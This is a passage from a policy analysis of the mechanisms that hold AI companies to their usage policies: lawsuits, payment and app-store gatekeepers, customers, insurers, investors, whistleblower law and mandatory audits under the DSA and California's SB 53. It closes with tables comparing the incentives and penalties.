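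US courts may strike down a law that imposes a direct duty. xAI sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, and Techdirt argued that the company had a good case because the ban was far too broad. xAI has also challenged a California law on disclosing training data, which the company called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Courts could block even a duty to publish enforcement figures. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech, because it probably violated the companies' freedom of speech.

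### Lawsuits by people who were harmed

Injured people can sue without waiting for a regulator, and a court can force the company to hand over documents. Character.AI announced new safety features about a day after Megan Garcia sued it over her son's death. In May 2025 the judge in that case let most of the claims go ahead and declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was protected speech. After that ruling, AI companies could no longer count on getting such cases dismissed before they had to hand over records.

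A plaintiff can use a company's usage policy to help show that the company knew about a danger, without having to prove that the company broke the policy. Damages have no fixed limit, and dozens of families can sue over the same event, as they have over Tumbler Ridge.

Lawsuits work best for severe harms to identifiable people. If a scam run with a chatbot takes $300 from each of 10,000 pensioners, few of them will learn that a chatbot was involved, and fewer will hire a lawyer. Plaintiffs also have to prove that the company's failure caused the harm. And when a company settles, as Character.AI did, internal documents that might have shown how it enforced its rules can stay private.

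Companies may also respond to liability by enforcing their policies too strictly. The easiest way to guard against a suit like the Raines' is to close the account of anyone who mentions suicide, which would be cruel to most of those people.

Companies can also sue their users. xAI, which was already facing lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images, sued a user in July 2026 for making illegal images, Techdirt reported. The lawsuit is a form of enforcement, but it may also help xAI argue that the user, and not Grok's design, was to blame.

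### Gatekeepers, customers, insurers and investors

A gatekeeper is a private firm, such as an app store or payment processor, that can force another firm to act by refusing it service. It can do this within days and without going to court.

Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, banned sexual images of real people. But it hosted models that could imitate particular people, and users combined these with other models to make pornography. In spring 2025, Civitai tightened its rules under pressure from payment companies. Its card processor dropped it anyway in May because it still allowed adult content, and that same month Civitai banned models that imitated real people.

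Civitai attributed that last ban partly to new laws, including the Take It Down Act, so pressure from payment companies doesn't fully explain it. The ban also moved some of the problem to Hugging Face, where users uploaded thousands of the models.

Payment companies have no duty to be fair to the people they affect. Two months after Civitai lost its processor, the game shop itch.io hid its adult games from search results, including many that broke no law, while it dealt with pressure from payment companies. Game designers can't appeal to those companies. App stores have a conflict of interest because they earn commission from the apps they are supposed to police. Apple and Google removed nudify apps mainly after outsiders sent them lists.

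Large customers can demand audits and cancel contracts. Among certified firms in China, those whose customers monitored them closely complied more fully with the standards. But customers mostly protect themselves. A bank that buys Claude will care more about the safety of its own data than about whether Anthropic bans a stalker. Customers can also use their power to demand fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did.

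Insurers could in principle charge careless companies more, or require them to employ enough reviewers. But they don't yet have enough claims data to price the risk well, and so far some have chosen not to cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An uninsured company bears its own losses, which may make it more careful, but then no insurer has a financial interest in checking its work.

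Investors can sell their shares, or sue if a company misled them. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator that it had described misuse of users' data as a possibility when it knew that misuse had happened. An AI company might face a similar charge if it tells investors that misuse "could" occur while its reviewers read about it every day. But investors lose money only if an enforcement failure hurts the company, so they may be happy with weak enforcement that stays out of the news.

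### Whistleblowers

Most of these mechanisms are limited because outsiders don't know what happened inside the company. Employees can reveal this, as Frances Haugen did with documents from Facebook that included figures no outsider could have calculated.

SB 53 prohibits AI developers from punishing certain employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report.

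These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the group, including one that removed contractors. This matters for usage policies because companies often hire contractors to review flagged content.

Whistleblower protection also depends on what the employee reports. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. A reviewer who complains that managers ignored a threat against one woman would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, and ignoring the threat may break the company's usage policy without breaking any law.

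Broader whistleblower protection puts users' privacy at risk. Reviewers see private conversations, and a reviewer who copies a thousand of them to prove a point exposes the people who wrote them. SB 53 handles this sensibly by protecting reports to officials and managers but not to the press. A law on usage policies could do the same and let the regulator request the conversations it needs.

### Mandatory audits

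Audits don't require an employee to take a risk, but they work better when the company doesn't choose or pay the auditor, as the Gujarat experiment showed.

The Digital Services Act already requires annual independent audits of the largest platforms and search engines, and these cover Article 14. ChatGPT's designation in August 2026 brings OpenAI under that rule. But the audited company pays for the audit and picks the auditor. The Act reduces this problem by limiting how long a company can keep the same auditor and what other work the auditor may do for it, though a lenient auditor can still expect to find more clients.

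California does not yet require audits of large AI developers. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required them, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose how far outsiders were involved.

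On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced AB 1, which would build on SB 53. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that the bill would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems in it. Auditors who work inside a company would see far more than auditors who visit once a year, but daily contact with the people they are checking could make them less independent. Rotating them, as agencies do with inspectors, would reduce that risk.

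An audit of safety frameworks would not cover usage policies. To check those, an auditor would have to read at least some flagged conversations, and users could reasonably object to another stranger reading their chats.

### When promises bind, companies may promise less

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a company would gain $3 million in goodwill by promising that a person will review every violent conversation within a day, and the reviews would cost $10 million. Assume the authorities always catch a broken promise. The table shows the company's gain or loss under three different laws.

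| The company's choice | No penalty | $12 million penalty for breaking the promise | $12 million penalty for not doing the reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Promises the reviews and does them | −$7 million | −$7 million | −$7 million |
| Promises the reviews and doesn't do them | +$3 million | −$9 million | −$9 million |
| Promises nothing and does nothing | $0 | $0 | −$12 million |

If there is no penalty for breaking the promise, the company makes it and then breaks it. If the law punishes broken promises, the company doesn't make the promise, and raising the penalty to $100 million wouldn't change that. The company does the reviews only if the law directly requires them.

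SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework on ten listed subjects, such as how they set risk thresholds and respond to incidents. But the law sets hardly any minimum standards for the framework's content. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that companies basically had to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

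There is little evidence so far that binding laws have made companies promise less. Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code fits the prediction that they would, and OpenAI's argument about ambiguous wording shows why a vague promise is useful to a company. But OpenAI deleted its ban on military uses in 2024, when no law held it to that ban, so companies also weaken their rules for other reasons. Customers and legislators may also notice if a company suddenly stops promising something.

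A shorter usage policy wouldn't always be worse. If OpenAI had dropped its ban on targeted campaign messages in 2023, when ChatGPT was still writing them on request, the public would at least have known that the company wasn't preventing them. Dropping a rule is most dangerous when it protects people who aren't customers, such as the targets of stalkers, because they have no say in the contract. For those rules, a legislature would do better to set a minimum duty itself and let companies add their own promises.

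The table below compares the mechanisms. "Indirectly" means that the mechanism can punish harm the usage policy was meant to prevent, but not the failure to enforce the policy.

| Mechanism | Who can detect a failure | Who can punish it | Size of penalty | Covers the usage policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deception law | FTC and state attorneys general, often after press reports | The same agencies, through courts | State law: up to $2,500 (California) or $10,000 (Florida) per violation; FTC: large once a company breaks an order | Only if the company misled people about enforcement |
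| EU Digital Services Act, Article 14 | Users, auditors, regulators | European Commission or national regulators | Up to 6% of turnover | Yes, for services the Act covers |
| California's SB 53 | Whistleblowers, press, attorney general | Attorney general only | Up to $1 million per violation | Publication only; binds the safety framework |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Disclosure only |
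| Take It Down Act | The person in the image | FTC | More than $50,000 per violation | Only for intimate images |
| Canadian duty to report threats | Police or a regulator, probably after an attack | Not settled | Not settled | Only for threats of violence |
| Damages suits | Victims, then courts through company records | Courts | No fixed limit | Indirectly |
| App stores and payment processors | The gatekeeper, usually after complaints | The gatekeeper | Loss of sales or payments | If the gatekeeper chooses |
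| Large customers | The customer, through its contract | The customer | Loss of the contract | If the customer cares, and it may want looser rules |
| Insurers | The insurer, if it asks for records | The insurer | Higher premiums or no cover | Indirectly |
| Investors | Investors, mostly from public disclosures | Investors, courts, securities regulator | Lower share price, damages or fines | Only if failures threaten the company's value |
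| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Nobody directly; the evidence helps others punish | None for the broken promise itself | Rarely under SB 53 |
| Mandatory audit | The auditor | A regulator that acts on the findings | Depends on the regulator | In the EU, through Article 14; not yet in California |
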